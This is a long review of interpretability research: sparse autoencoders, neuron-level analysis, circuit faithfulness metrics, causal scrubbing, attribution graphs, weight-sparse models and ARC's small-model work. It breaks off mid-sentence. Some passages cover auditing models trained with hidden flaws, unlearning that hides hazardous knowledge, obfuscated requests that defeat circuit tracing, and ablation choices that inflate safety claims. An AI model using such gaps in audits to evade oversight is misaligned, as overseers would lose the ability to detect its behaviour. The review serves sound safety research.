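A test of whether SAEs find what a network has learned should give a lower score for a network that has learned nothing. Heap and colleagues checked this in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025). They replaced the trained weights of Pythia language models with random numbers, trained SAEs on the resulting activations, and scored the units' interpretability with an automated pipeline. In many settings, the random networks had interpretability and reconstruction scores similar to those of the trained networks.

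This is probably because the text has structure even when the network has none. A random network still turns the token "Dallas" into a recognizable pattern. An SAE can learn a unit for that pattern, and a language model will then describe the unit correctly. A high average score is therefore not evidence that the features reflect training, though this result doesn't mean that features from trained networks are equally shallow.

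*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which tested SAEs on artificial data with known features, also ran a control on real models. Its baselines fixed part of the SAE, such as the directions of the units, at random values and trained the rest. These partly random SAEs scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained ones. They scored 0.69 against 0.72 at predicting a property of the text from a few units, and 0.73 against 0.72 when researchers used units to edit the model's behavior. If SAEs were useful because they learn the right directions, fixing those directions at random should have lowered these scores far more.

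### Different runs, different units

Two SAEs trained on the same model and data can also learn different features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) changed only the random starting values for training. With SAEs of about 131,000 units on part of Llama 3 8B, an open-weight model from Meta, two runs shared only 30 percent of their features. Pooling two such runs would give about 223,000 distinct features, and a third run would probably add more.

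Low overlap between two SAEs' features doesn't necessarily mean the features are artifacts. If a model has many millions of real features, two small dictionaries could each find a different sample of them, though neither would then be close to complete. The amount of overlap also depends on the SAE's design. An older type with a penalty on activity was more stable than the TopK type. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE divides up the activations in a useful way, but that nobody should treat its features as the definitive list.

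Larger dictionaries don't show which units are right, because units split as dictionaries grow. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) trained a second SAE on the unit directions of the first. It decomposed a unit for Einstein into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". This could count as one feature or three, and neither the reconstruction error nor the interpretability score determines which count is right.

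### The case for going back to neurons

All of this work assumed that single neurons were the wrong unit. The best-known example of the problem is a neuron in Inception v1, an early image-recognition network, that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Anthropic (2023) cited this neuron when it introduced its SAE method, and reported that the median neuron of a small language model scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability.

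Nick Cammarata, who worked on the early neuron studies at OpenAI and is now at Goodfire, argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) that the field misread this evidence. The essay proposes replacing superposition with "recursive generalization", in which a neuron starts with one function and adds related ones. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the trained neuron might think it combined unrelated things.

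Cammarata also reinterprets the classic examples. On this account, the cat-and-car neuron responds to a V shape that cats and cars share. The best-known superposition circuit, which Cammarata and Olah found in 2019, seemed to spread a car feature across a set of dog neurons so that later neurons could recover it. Cammarata now says that no later neuron reads that combination, and knows of no other published circuit with the structure this would require.

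The strongest evidence in the essay comes from retraining. Almost none of the neurons in the last layer of Inception v1 were easy to interpret. Cammarata retrained the model with architectural changes that help deep layers learn, keeping its size and training data the same, and 99 to 100 percent of the neurons in that layer were then easy to interpret. Versions across a 300-fold range of sizes were also broadly interpretable. The smaller versions had neurons for broader categories, such as cars in general, whereas superposition would predict neurons that mix more unrelated things.

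This shows that a network of that kind can be legible, but the improved model is a different network from the one that convinced the field. Cammarata tried to address this by retraining the original architecture and following its least legible neurons as they developed. Those neurons also seemed to spread into adjacent subjects, although the deep layers were still messy.

The figures for language models are rougher. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, Cammarata estimates that about 90 percent of neuron "poles" have one main function, 7 percent have two related functions, and 2 to 4 percent are not yet understood. A pole is either the strongly positive or the strongly negative end of a neuron's range. Qwen3-32B has 64 layers of 25,600 neurons, or about 3.3 million poles, so even on this estimate about 65,000 to 130,000 poles remain unexplained.

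### What a neuron adds to the model

Neurons have a technical advantage over SAE units. The neurons in question are in the MLP, the part of each layer that processes each token separately. Each neuron has a fixed vector w, and the MLP's output is the sum of these vectors, each multiplied by its neuron's activation a:

```
MLP output = a₁w₁ + a₂w₂ + a₃w₃ + …
```

Writing an MLP layer's output as a sum over its neurons has the same form as an SAE's decoder, but it is exact, requires no second network to be trained, and has a number of units known in advance. The sum may still have too many terms for anyone to follow. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as SAEs for tracing circuits, which removes one of the main reasons for preferring SAEs.

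In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Goodfire's companion paper to Cammarata's essay, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) switched off the weakest 92.2 percent of neuron activations in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B together, and the model's loss rose by 2.9 percent. They call this effect modest, but on the illustrative loss curve used for SAEs above, a rise from 2.0 to 2.058 is equivalent to losing about 69 percent of the training compute. The weak activations therefore matter for a complete account of the model, even if the strong ones are enough for many purposes.

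Tigges and colleagues then had AI agents write a description of each neuron they studied and tested the descriptions. A judge could predict whether a neuron would activate in a passage with 95 percent accuracy, but the comparison was with random text, which made the test easier. In a second test, closer to Gao's, they switched a neuron off, replaced its strong activations with ones simulated from the description, and measured how much of the damage this repaired. The simulation repaired 73 percent of the repairable damage. This is better evidence than a correlation because it depends on the neuron's effect on the model. However, the test covers only strong activations and doesn't show what would happen if simulations replaced all the neurons at once.

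Two posts by researchers in Anthropic's Fellows program study the vector a neuron adds when it activates. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that promotes the token "John" both for John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool, and for the Gospel writer John. The neuron's automated description, which is based on when it activates, doesn't mention "John". The neuron looks incoherent when judged by its inputs, even though its function is obvious from its output.

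In the cases that Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1 percent of the time or less. A neuron's output also kept roughly the same meaning across most layers. Making the model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, but these generally represented concepts related to the fact. The 1 percent figure covers only what a neuron adds on one occasion, so it does not rule out neurons that add one concept in some contexts and an unrelated one in others.

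### Neurons as safety tools

Shone and Dunlap's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026) tests whether neurons are useful for safety work. They chose neurons with a Claude agent or a simple similarity search, using the passages that activate each neuron, its description and its effect on the output. The neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity search did, but usually not as well as classifiers trained on labeled examples. For steering, adding a neuron's output vector worked about as well as methods that require training.

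Neurons are most useful for detecting a behavior when nobody has labeled examples of it, for instance because the problem is new. A laboratory that already has good examples should usually train a classifier instead.

Neurons also make it easier to compare two versions of a model. Fine-tuning changes a network's weights but leaves each neuron in its place, so researchers can compare the same neuron before and after. With SAEs, they would have to reuse the old dictionary, which may lack the new feature, or train another and match up the units. Shone and Dunlap found that neuron comparisons helped an auditor discover hidden behavior in models deliberately trained to have flaws. They also examined models that had supposedly unlearned hazardous cybersecurity knowledge, and most of the unlearning methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it.

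### Objections to the neuron results

Several researchers think the claims for neurons go too far. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a summary of MIT Technology Review's reporting, quotes reactions to Cammarata's essay. Chris Potts of Stanford called the essay little more than a hunch and said it does not make the underlying problems easier. Neel Nanda found the work interesting but did not think it significantly changed the overall picture. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01 percent of the inner workings of top models.

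Hilton's figure and Cammarata's 90 percent could both be about right. Someone can know that one neuron responds to Dallas and another promotes "Austin" without knowing how thousands of neurons combine to write a program or determine whether the model lies. Cammarata accepts that some readers have taken the claims too far, and that it is still an open question how much combinations of neurons matter.

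The 90 percent also depends on an auditor's judgment about how strong an activation must be to count and how closely two subjects must be related to count as one job. A neuron for the *Titanic* also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, which a generous auditor would call one theme and a strict one might call three. Cammarata concedes that these choices change the number, but argues that why things share a neuron matters more than how many there are. That is a fair scientific argument, but the percentage is still a poor basis for funding decisions. Tigges and colleagues, who include Cammarata, also acknowledge that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic, meaning they have several unrelated roles.

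Some older evidence counts against using neurons as the unit. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* compares neurons in AlexNet, an early image network, with principal components, the directions along which activations vary most. The neurons gave less complete explanations, and a user study found them less interpretable. This is consistent with Cammarata's view that early architectures were unusually messy, but also with neurons being a poor unit in general.

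Even if the neurons are clean, superposition may remain elsewhere in the model. Neurons can also respond to several things without superposition. For example, if two features lie at 45 degrees to two neurons, both neurons respond to both features, although there are no more features than neurons. *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* separates the two ideas for this reason. In *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects superposition-like compression in the residual stream, the running vector that each layer reads and adds to, but not in the MLP neurons, because the residual stream needs compression much more and superposition everywhere would create too much interference. If so, researchers can read what each MLP neuron writes but may still need a dictionary to read the resulting activation.

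Researchers assign a meaning to a direction whether they interpret neurons or SAE features. A more basic problem is that a direction's effect can depend on its strength and on which other directions are added with it. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained a single vector that steers a model toward four different tasks when added at four different strengths, and found pairs of vectors that each steer toward one task but together steer toward an unrelated one. These results show that a description of a direction is incomplete unless researchers test it at several strengths and in combination with others. Hewitt searched for these vectors, though, so the results don't show that a model's own neurons behave this way.

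### What the dispute means for a program's record

If Cammarata is mostly right, laboratories spent years refining dictionaries to untangle neurons that were largely readable already. The dictionary work would have produced little for the effort, but a near-complete account of a network would be more feasible than it seemed in 2024. Anyone who ended an ambitious program because its SAEs disappointed would have mistaken a failure of the method for evidence against the aim. The question already matters commercially. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that Altman took a particular interest in Cammarata's work during OpenAI's talks with Goodfire.

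But the same reasoning could excuse any failure if a program may switch units whenever one gives poor results. Neurons should therefore have to pass the tests that SAEs did badly on. Auditors who don't know which network they are examining should find far fewer legible neurons in a random network than in a trained one. Descriptions should distinguish a neuron's subject from closely related ones, not only from random text. Researchers should also replace a whole layer's activations with simulated ones, then several layers', and report the loss in effective compute. Results on these tests could be compared across units, unlike the 3 percent, 90 percent and 0.01 percent figures.

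## How much of a model's behavior known circuits explain

Researchers study circuits to learn how a network's units combine to produce an answer, which even a description of every unit would not show. They often report what share of a behavior a circuit explains, and that share depends on the denominator they choose.

The same piece of work can yield four very different figures for how much of a model is explained. Suppose researchers study 100 questions about state capitals and find a convincing circuit for 25 of them, or 25 percent of the prompts. When they disable everything outside the circuit on those 25 questions, the model keeps 80 percent of its preference for the right answer. The circuit contains 50 of the 5,000 active components, or 1 percent. Naming capitals is one of many thousands of tasks the model can do, so the share of tasks explained is close to zero.

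### Disabling parts of the model

To test whether a circuit is sufficient, researchers ablate everything outside it, overwriting the other components' activations with values that carry no information about the question. If the circuit is sufficient, the model still answers correctly. To test whether the circuit is necessary, they ablate only the circuit, which should stop the model from answering correctly. The whole model trivially passes both tests, so a useful circuit also has to be small.

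The most studied circuit is one that Kevin Wang and other researchers described in 2022 in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", the model should continue with "Mary", the indirect object. Wang's team subtracted the model's score for "John" from its score for "Mary", then divided the difference that remained after ablation by the original difference, according to *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024).

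A made-up example shows how much the score depends on the ablation. The full model scores Mary, the right name, 4 points above the wrong one. One group of attention heads (the units that move information between tokens) contributes 3 of those points by copying the right name, and another head contributes 1. The proposed circuit contains only the first group. A third component, also outside the circuit, signals that a name should come next, and the copying heads work at half strength without that signal.

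| Values written over everything outside the circuit | Preference for Mary | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Averages over similar sentences with other names | 3 | 75% |
| Averages over ordinary text | 1.5 | 37.5% |
| Values from the same sentence with the names swapped | 2 | 50% |

Averaging over similar sentences removes the extra head's 1-point contribution, because it depends on the names. The signal that a name comes next remains, because all the sentences share it. Averaging over ordinary text removes both. Swapping the names keeps the signal, but the extra head then pushes 1 point toward John.

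Even the same experiment can produce two scores. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for mechanistic interpretability methods, subtract the result of ablating the entire model:

```
faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(empty)) / (m(full model) − m(empty))
```

Here m is the preference for the right name. In the first two rows, m(empty) is 0 because the averages favor neither name, so the scores don't change. With the names swapped, the fully ablated model prefers John by 4, so m(empty) is −4 and the third score becomes (2 + 4)/(4 + 4), or 75 percent instead of 50.

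Miller and colleagues found that real scores are also highly sensitive to choices like these. No two of the seven earlier studies they compared had used the same ablation method. Some studies overwrote whole components, and others overwrote only the connections between them. Wang's team described its circuit as a set of connections but tested it by overwriting components. Miller and colleagues conclude that the ablation partly determines which task the circuit has to perform.

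This matters for safety claims. Suppose researchers want to explain why a model refuses harmful requests, and they test a circuit by replacing all activity outside it with averages over harmful requests. Those averages already contain the information that the request is harmful, so the circuit could score 100 percent without including the components that detect harm, which an auditor would most want to understand.

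Published circuits also vary in how well they fit the idea of a small, self-contained mechanism. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) formally tests whether each of six published circuits preserves the model's behavior, whether the behavior is concentrated in that circuit, and whether the circuit contains anything unnecessary. For two of the circuits, removing 20 percent of the connections made little difference to how well they approximated the model.

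### Self-repair

The necessity test assumes that removing one part of a model doesn't change how the rest works, but often it does. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) describes experiments on factual recall in which knocking out one attention layer caused another to increase its effect and partly make up for the loss. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) reports that models also partly make up for the loss of single attention heads, on ordinary training text and across model sizes and families.

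Suppose the copying heads in the Mary example contribute 3 points to the preference, but later heads supply 2 points when the copying heads are ablated. The ablation then lowers the preference by only 1 point, which makes the copying heads look a third as important as they are. It is also unclear whether the later heads belong in the circuit. They do little in the intact model, but leaving them out leads to wrong predictions about what happens when the copying heads are ablated.

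Other heads push against the right answer. If one such head subtracts 1 point, a circuit that leaves it out could score 5 points to the full model's 4, or 125 percent. MIB therefore has two scores, one that rewards good performance and another that penalizes departures from the full model in either direction. The second is better for understanding the model, since a circuit that outperforms the model has left something out.

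### Causal scrubbing

Ablation can show that a component matters, but it doesn't test what researchers say the component represents. A method from Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing*, which the AI safety nonprofit published in 2022, tests both. Take the claim that one part of a model represents the state, another represents the request for a capital, and nothing else affects the answer "Austin". If this is right, the state part should work equally well with an activation from a question about Houston. Causal scrubbing makes every swap that the hypothesis permits:

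1. Pick a question at random, such as the one about Dallas, and start from the model's output.
2. For each component that the hypothesis calls important, pick another input that should give it the same meaning. For the state part, this could be any question about a city in Texas.
3. For the components that the hypothesis calls irrelevant, use activations from a random input.
4. Do the same for whatever feeds into the important components, and continue back to the tokens.
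5. Run the model with all the swaps in place, repeat for many questions, and measure how much of the performance survives.

Redwood's researchers tried this on a small network that decides whether a string of parentheses is balanced. They claimed that the network relies on three attention heads, two that check that the string starts with an open parenthesis and has equal numbers of each kind, and one that checks that no parenthesis closes before it opens. They scored the hypothesis by how much of the network's performance it recovered, where 100 percent is the original model's loss and 0 percent is the loss after shuffling the right answers. The hypothesis recovered 88 percent when it included details of how the first two heads compute their checks, 84 percent with details for the third head instead, and 72 percent with both.

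The score fell as the hypothesis became more specific, because a more specific hypothesis permits more swaps. A hypothesis that everything in the model matters permits no swaps and would score 100 percent. So a high score means little unless the reader also knows how specific the hypothesis is.

The method also exposed a weakness in an accepted explanation of induction heads, which continue repeated patterns. For instance, an induction head predicts "Sally" after the second "Aunt" in a text that has already mentioned Aunt Sally. The simple account recovered only 35 percent of the performance in a two-layer model. A revised account, in which the head can compare three consecutive tokens instead of one and information can flow along more paths, recovered 86 percent.

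It is hard to say whether 86 percent is good. A few months later, one of the developers wrote, "I don't really know what those numbers mean." A score of 95 percent would have suggested that an explanation was basically correct, but the actual explanations might be good enough for safety work or too incomplete to be useful. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research later wrote that nobody had produced a very faithful explanation of a non-toy model, and that the group had stopped working on interpretability partly because of these results.

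Causal scrubbing can also pass a wrong explanation. If the test questions include only one city from each state, no swap can distinguish a component that represents the city from one that represents the state. The method's developers proposed letting an adversary add details to each hypothesis to find what the hypothesis had left out.

### Anthropic's circuit tracing

Anthropic's best-known circuit work starts from a single prompt instead of a task. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) trains a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the SAE. The transcoder reads the residual stream and predicts the MLPs' outputs, whereas an SAE reconstructs its own input. Only a small number of its features are active at once, and each can contribute to the predicted outputs of its own layer and all later ones. Replacing the MLPs with the transcoder gives a "replacement model", which keeps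 the original attention layers.

The largest replacement model for a small 18-layer model had 10 million features and chose the same next token as the original on 50 percent of test prompts. The test included only prompts that the original got right with less than 80 percent confidence, so the 50 percent figure does not apply to ordinary text. The transcoder's normalized reconstruction error was about 11.5 percent. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku, the production model in Anthropic's published case studies, had 30 million features and an error of 21.7 percent.

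A match rate of 50 percent is too low for explaining a particular answer, so the researchers adjust the replacement model for each prompt. They add back the transcoder's errors and fix the attention patterns at the values the original model used. The adjusted model's output then matches the original's exactly, by construction. It would match even if the transcoder had learned nothing, because the error terms would supply whatever the transcoder failed to reproduce.

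An attribution graph shows how the adjusted model reached its answer. Its nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the errors and the possible outputs. The connection from a feature s to a later feature t has the strength

```
A(s→t) = a(s) · w(s→t)
```

where a is how active the first feature is and w is the weight between them on this prompt. If a Texas feature has an activation of 2 and a weight of 1.5 to a feature that promotes "Austin", it contributes 3. All the contributions to a feature add up to the input that determines its activation.

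Two scores measure how far a graph depends on errors, which nobody can interpret. Researchers first ignore the signs of the contributions and scale those entering each node so that they add up to 1. Suppose the output gets 0.8 of its input from the "Austin" feature and 0.2 from an error node, and the "Austin" feature gets 0.75 from the Dallas token and 0.25 from another error node. The replacement score counts only unbroken paths from the tokens to the output, so it is 0.8 × 0.75, or 0.60. The completeness score gives partial credit. It averages the error-free share of each node's input, weighted by the node's influence on the output:

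```
completeness = (1 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.75) / (1 + 0.8) = 0.78
```

One of the real graphs has similar scores, 0.61 for replacement and 0.80 for completeness. Neither score depends on whether anyone understands the features or whether the original model computes its answer the same way.

The graphs are also too large to read whole, since even a short prompt's graph can have millions of connections. Ameisen and colleagues usually remove about nine tenths of the nodes, which lowers completeness by roughly a fifth. For one prompt about an acronym, a version with 236 nodes had a completeness of 0.87, and the default version with 55 nodes had 0.70.

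### Checking the graphs against the original model

The graph describes the replacement model, so researchers have to test its predictions on the original model. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) did this for the Dallas question. Suppressing the Dallas features in Claude 3.5 Haiku weakened the Texas features but left the features for naming a capital largely unchanged. Replacing the Texas features with California ones made the model answer "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the model works out the state on the way to the answer, although the researchers also found a shortcut alongside the two steps.

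Other predictions were only roughly right. When the model added 36 and 59, suppressing the features for a number ending in 6 changed its answer from 95 to 98, as if both last digits were 9. By the same logic, suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 should have given 92, but the model answered 91.

In a broader test, one feature's influence on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of switching off the first feature. The researchers also disturbed the adjusted replacement model and the original in the same way. One layer later, the resulting changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 would mean they pointed in the same direction), but discrepancies grew considerably over further layers. Short links in a graph therefore deserve more confidence than long chains, which an explanation of a complicated decision would probably need.

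### What the quarter of prompts means

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that attribution graphs gave them "satisfying insight" for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, though they say this is difficult to quantify. The figure is their own judgment of a method they built, on prompts they picked. They say that even in the successful cases their findings capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms, so the estimate doesn't mean they understood a quarter of Claude's behavior. The estimate also dates from March 2025 and concerns a model from October 2024, which makes it a poor guide to current models and methods.

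The published case studies come from the quarter of attempts that succeeded. Lindsey and colleagues call them a biased sample and present them as existence proofs. They work well for that purpose because one sound example is enough to show that a model can plan ahead. In about half the poems they studied, they found features for a planned rhyme before the line began. In the other half, the model may not have planned the rhyme, or the transcoder may have missed the features.

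The failures are similar because attribution graphs take attention patterns as given, so they cannot explain why the model attended to one token rather than another. In the Aunt Sally example, the graph shows only that "Sally" appeared earlier. For a multiple-choice question about the end of World War II, it shows that the model chose B because B was marked as correct, but not how the model identified 1945 as the right year.

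Circuits are also harder to trace on unusual inputs. In an example from Ameisen and colleagues, Claude refused a disguised request for password-stealing software, written with scrambled spelling and capital letters. Almost all the nodes on the disguised words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace the source of the refusal. This is a serious gap for safety work, because attackers write inputs like these on purpose.

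### Training networks to have small circuits

OpenAI tried to make the networks themselves easier to explain. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues trained small language models on Python code while forcing most of their weights to zero. In the sparsest models, only about 1 weight in 1,000 was nonzero. With so few connections per neuron, a model can't easily spread a concept over many parts of the network.

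Researchers wrote 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two next tokens, and searched for the smallest circuit that could do each one with a loss of 0.15, or about 86 percent probability on the right token. The circuits in a sparse model were about one sixteenth the size of those in a dense model that predicted code equally well.

One task is to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit for this task has 12 nodes and 9 connections. In the first layer, one neuron detects a quotation mark of either kind and another distinguishes single from double. Much later in the network, an attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and the second to copy its type. The model could still do the task with only this circuit, and deleting the circuit made the rest of the model fail at it.

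The 2022 circuit for Mary and John is far larger, with more than two dozen attention heads of 64 channels each, or over 1,500 channels, and it doesn't cover the MLPs. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Leo Gao reports explaining behaviors of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. The comparison somewhat favors the newer work because OpenAI trained its models to have small circuits, while Wang's team had to explain an existing network.

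OpenAI's ablation was also stricter, because Gao's team replaced everything outside the circuit with averages over the whole training distribution, while Wang's team used averages over the task's sentences. In the made-up example above, this is the difference between 75 and 37.5 percent.

The strongest evidence for these circuits is that Gao's team used one of them to predict new errors. To decide how many brackets to close at the end of a list, the model averages a signal for open brackets over the preceding text. The team reasoned that a very long list should dilute the average and that stray brackets in a comment should raise it. Both changes caused errors in the full model, and very long lists also caused errors in dense models of similar ability. An explanation that holds on inputs outside the original task is much less likely to have fit the original test by chance.

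### What the sparse circuits cost and leave out

Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models take 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to train and run as dense models of the same ability. They think sparse models are unlikely ever to match frontier models, and they had trouble scaling beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the models interpretable. For a fixed model size, using fewer nonzero weights made the circuits smaller but the model worse. Larger models improved this trade-off.

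They also tried linking a sparse model to an existing dense one, so that editing a readable component in the sparse model would have the same effect in the dense model. This worked for switching the type of quotation mark but less well for a second task. The results are preliminary, but the approach could be important because nobody would have to deploy a sparse model to use it.

OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) gives a full manual explanation for only three tasks. The researchers chose these tasks because they seemed simple, and spent about a day on each. The paper acknowledges that large parts of the models' computation remain uninterpreted, even though the models are much smaller than frontier ones.

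The circuits do not fully pass causal scrubbing either. Some components could take any value with the same supposed meaning without harming performance, but many could not. Replacing irrelevant components with values from random inputs also hurt the circuits' performance much more than replacing them with averages. Redwood's researchers object to averages because they put the model in a state it would never normally reach and remove variation it may depend on. Gao's team replies that an unnatural state should usually lower a circuit's score, so averages are unlikely to make a bad circuit look good. This plausibly answers the first objection but not the second, since a circuit may score well only because the averages have removed interference that is normally present.

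*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), a follow-up, reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models can be explained individually, unlike in dense models. This addresses a weakness of the original work, in which Gao found that randomly chosen neurons and connections were generally much harder to interpret than those in the selected circuits. But the choice of denominator matters here too, because a weight of zero needs no explanation. If 999 of every 1,000 weights are zero, researchers who count all weights could report that they had explained 99.9 percent of a network without studying any connections.

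### Comparing methods on the same tasks

Because every team has used its own models and ablations, it is hard to tell whether circuit methods are improving. MIB, by Mueller and colleagues, compares them on four tasks (the Mary and John task, arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions about colors, and school science questions). Each method ranks a model's connections by importance. Mueller and colleagues then build circuits of increasing size, from the top 0.1 percent of connections to all of them, and average the gap between each circuit's faithfulness and 1, so a perfect score is 0.

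Randomly chosen circuits scored about 0.7, where lower is better. The best methods scored about 0.01 on the Mary and John task in Llama 3.1 8B, and 0.18 on the harder science questions. The methods that did best overall either estimate each connection's effect from the model's gradients or learn which connections to keep. These results are good evidence of progress at finding the connections that matter.

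The average is less informative about small circuits. It weights all sizes equally, so circuits with 20 to 100 percent of the connections make up 80 percent of it, and a method could score very well even if its smallest circuits failed. The ranking also doesn't require anyone to know what the connections do.

A second part of MIB tests whether researchers can find where a model represents a particular quantity, such as the carried 1 in 17 + 25. They replace the activations that supposedly hold the carry with the ones from 30 + 47, which has no carry. If they have found the right place, the model should answer 32 instead of 42. Llama gave the predicted answer in at most 65 percent of such tests. When the quantity was the answer to an easy science question, the best methods succeeded almost every time.

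On MIB, SAE features did no better than the model's neurons, but Ameisen and colleagues found that transcoder features gave clearly better attribution graphs than neurons. The two studies used different tools and tests, so both results could be right. Still, MIB's result and the neuron circuits that Arora and colleagues traced give labs a reason to try neurons before training a dictionary.

The benchmark has already led to better methods. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), an account of a public competition based on MIB, reports gains from combining several circuit-finding methods and from discarding components whose effect was unstable. Entrants also located quantities more accurately by using nonlinear maps from the activations. But a more flexible map can more easily construct the quantity itself, so some of that gain may not reflect what the model represents.

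### Tests that every method fails

The "precisely zero" score Gao reports on the strongest metrics applies to circuits as well as feature descriptions. For circuits, the standard Gao has in mind is causal scrubbing, or a successor to it, with no loss of performance. Redwood reported partial scores above zero for its toy models, but these fall short of that standard.

Such tests are still useful targets. A circuit that passed one would be a clear advance, whereas another high score on a lenient ablation might reflect only the choice of ablation. Gao thinks researchers have little incentive to use the harder tests, because a rigorous circuit may look no more impressive than an older, less faithful one. Shlegeris similarly says that causal scrubbing has seen limited use because it makes people's explanations look bad.

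One commenter on Gao's essay questions whether even an approximate version of the goal is realistic. Answering a question about a model with certainty requires showing that no hidden structure in the network changes the answer. The commenter had once hoped that good but incomplete arguments could come close, but became less optimistic because of self-repair and attention heads that lower the score of the right answer. Gao's nearer goal is a fully interpretable model as capable as GPT-1, OpenAI's language model from 2018, which might reveal patterns that recur in larger networks.

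## Full understanding tested on very small models

Even GPT-1, whose abilities Gao hopes to match with a fully interpretable model, has more than 100 million parameters, or weights. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI alignment, starts with much smaller networks. In January 2026 it released *AlgZoo*, a collection of models with 8 to 1,408 parameters that each do a simple task, such as finding the position of the second-largest number in a list. ARC believes it more or less fully understands a model with 32 parameters. It has not fully understood one with 432, despite substantial effort.

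ARC can make these statements because it has committed itself to a definition of understanding, with a pass mark.

### An explanation that yields a number

For ARC, explaining a model means producing a mechanistic estimate of how well it performs, deduced from the model's structure. Running the model on 1,000 random lists and counting 953 right answers also gives an estimate, but it relies on the untried lists resembling the tried ones.

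ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) illustrates how strict this rule is. Suppose a model's known structure suggests an average output of 0, but the model outputs 1 on all 100 inputs tried, out of 2ⁿ possible inputs. A sampling method would estimate the average as 1, but a mechanistic method must answer 100/2ⁿ because it has found no structural reason for the other inputs to behave the same way. ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic", so it still has to judge borderline cases itself.

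Some mechanistic estimates are no better than a guess made without looking inside the model. For example, anyone could guess an accuracy of 10 percent for a model that chooses among ten positions. ARC therefore scores estimates in two ways.

The first score compares a mechanistic method's squared error with that of random sampling for the same amount of compute. If a model's true accuracy is p, testing it on N random inputs gives an expected squared error of p(1 − p)/N. The 432-parameter model has an accuracy of 95.3 percent, so testing it on 10,000 random lists would typically give an estimate within about 0.2 percentage points of that. Those runs take roughly 29 million multiplications. A mechanistic method matches sampling if it is at least as accurate for the same amount of work. To prevent a method from passing by simply stating 95.3 percent, ARC suggests adding enough noise to the weights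 to change the accuracy significantly, and averaging the squared error over many noisy copies.

Sampling is hard to beat for estimating ordinary accuracy, but it is very poor at estimating the probability of rare disasters. In an example from ARC, a catastrophe happens only when three independent conditions hold, each with a probability of one in a million. Someone who knew this structure could estimate each probability separately, using about 3 million samples in all, and multiply them to get 10⁻¹⁸. Sampling the catastrophe directly would take about 10¹⁸ runs. Olah's "never" raises this kind of question, which is why ARC wants methods that do at least as well as sampling everywhere.

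The second score is surprise accounting, which ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* introduced in 2024. An outcome with probability p carries −log₂ p bits of surprise, so a yes-or-no check with even odds adds 1 bit. The total is the surprise of every check in the explanation, plus any surprise that remains about the model's actual accuracy. ARC counts a model as fully understood when this total is no higher than the number of bits of optimization that selected the model. For example, if only one in 2⁴⁰ random settings of the weights would do as well, training supplied about 40 bits. An explanation with a much higher total leaves something as a coincidence when there is a reason for it.

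### The 10-parameter model

The smallest model that ARC works through reads two numbers, x₀ and x₁, and must pick the position of the smaller one, since that is the second largest of two. It is a recurrent network, which reads one number at a time and uses the same weights at each step. It has two neurons, a and b, which can't go below zero. ARC's analysis led to a hand-built version that is always right:

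```
after x₀:   a = max(x₀, 0)            b = max(−x₀, 0)
after x₁:   a′ = max(x₁ − a + b, 0)   b′ = max(a − b − x₁, 0)
scores:     first = a′ − b′           second = b′ − a′
```

Since a − b is always x₀, the score for the first position is x₁ − x₀ and the score for the second is x₀ − x₁. For the list 3, 5, the scores are 2 and −2, so the model correctly picks the first position.

The trained model's weights only approximate this. The lines where its neurons switch on or off divide the plane of possible inputs into six regions. Within each region, the second score minus the first equals c₀x₀ − c₁x₁, where c₀ and c₁ are positive constants for that region. In four regions, one constant is larger, and this always favors the right answer. The line x₀ = x₁ runs through the other two regions, where the constants are equal to within about 1 part in 2¹¹ (2,048).

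The model therefore changes its answer along a line very slightly tilted from x₀ = x₁, and it gets the inputs between the two lines wrong. A difference of 1/2,048 in slope is an angle of about 1/4,096 radians. There is one such wedge on each side of the origin, and a full circle is 2π radians, so

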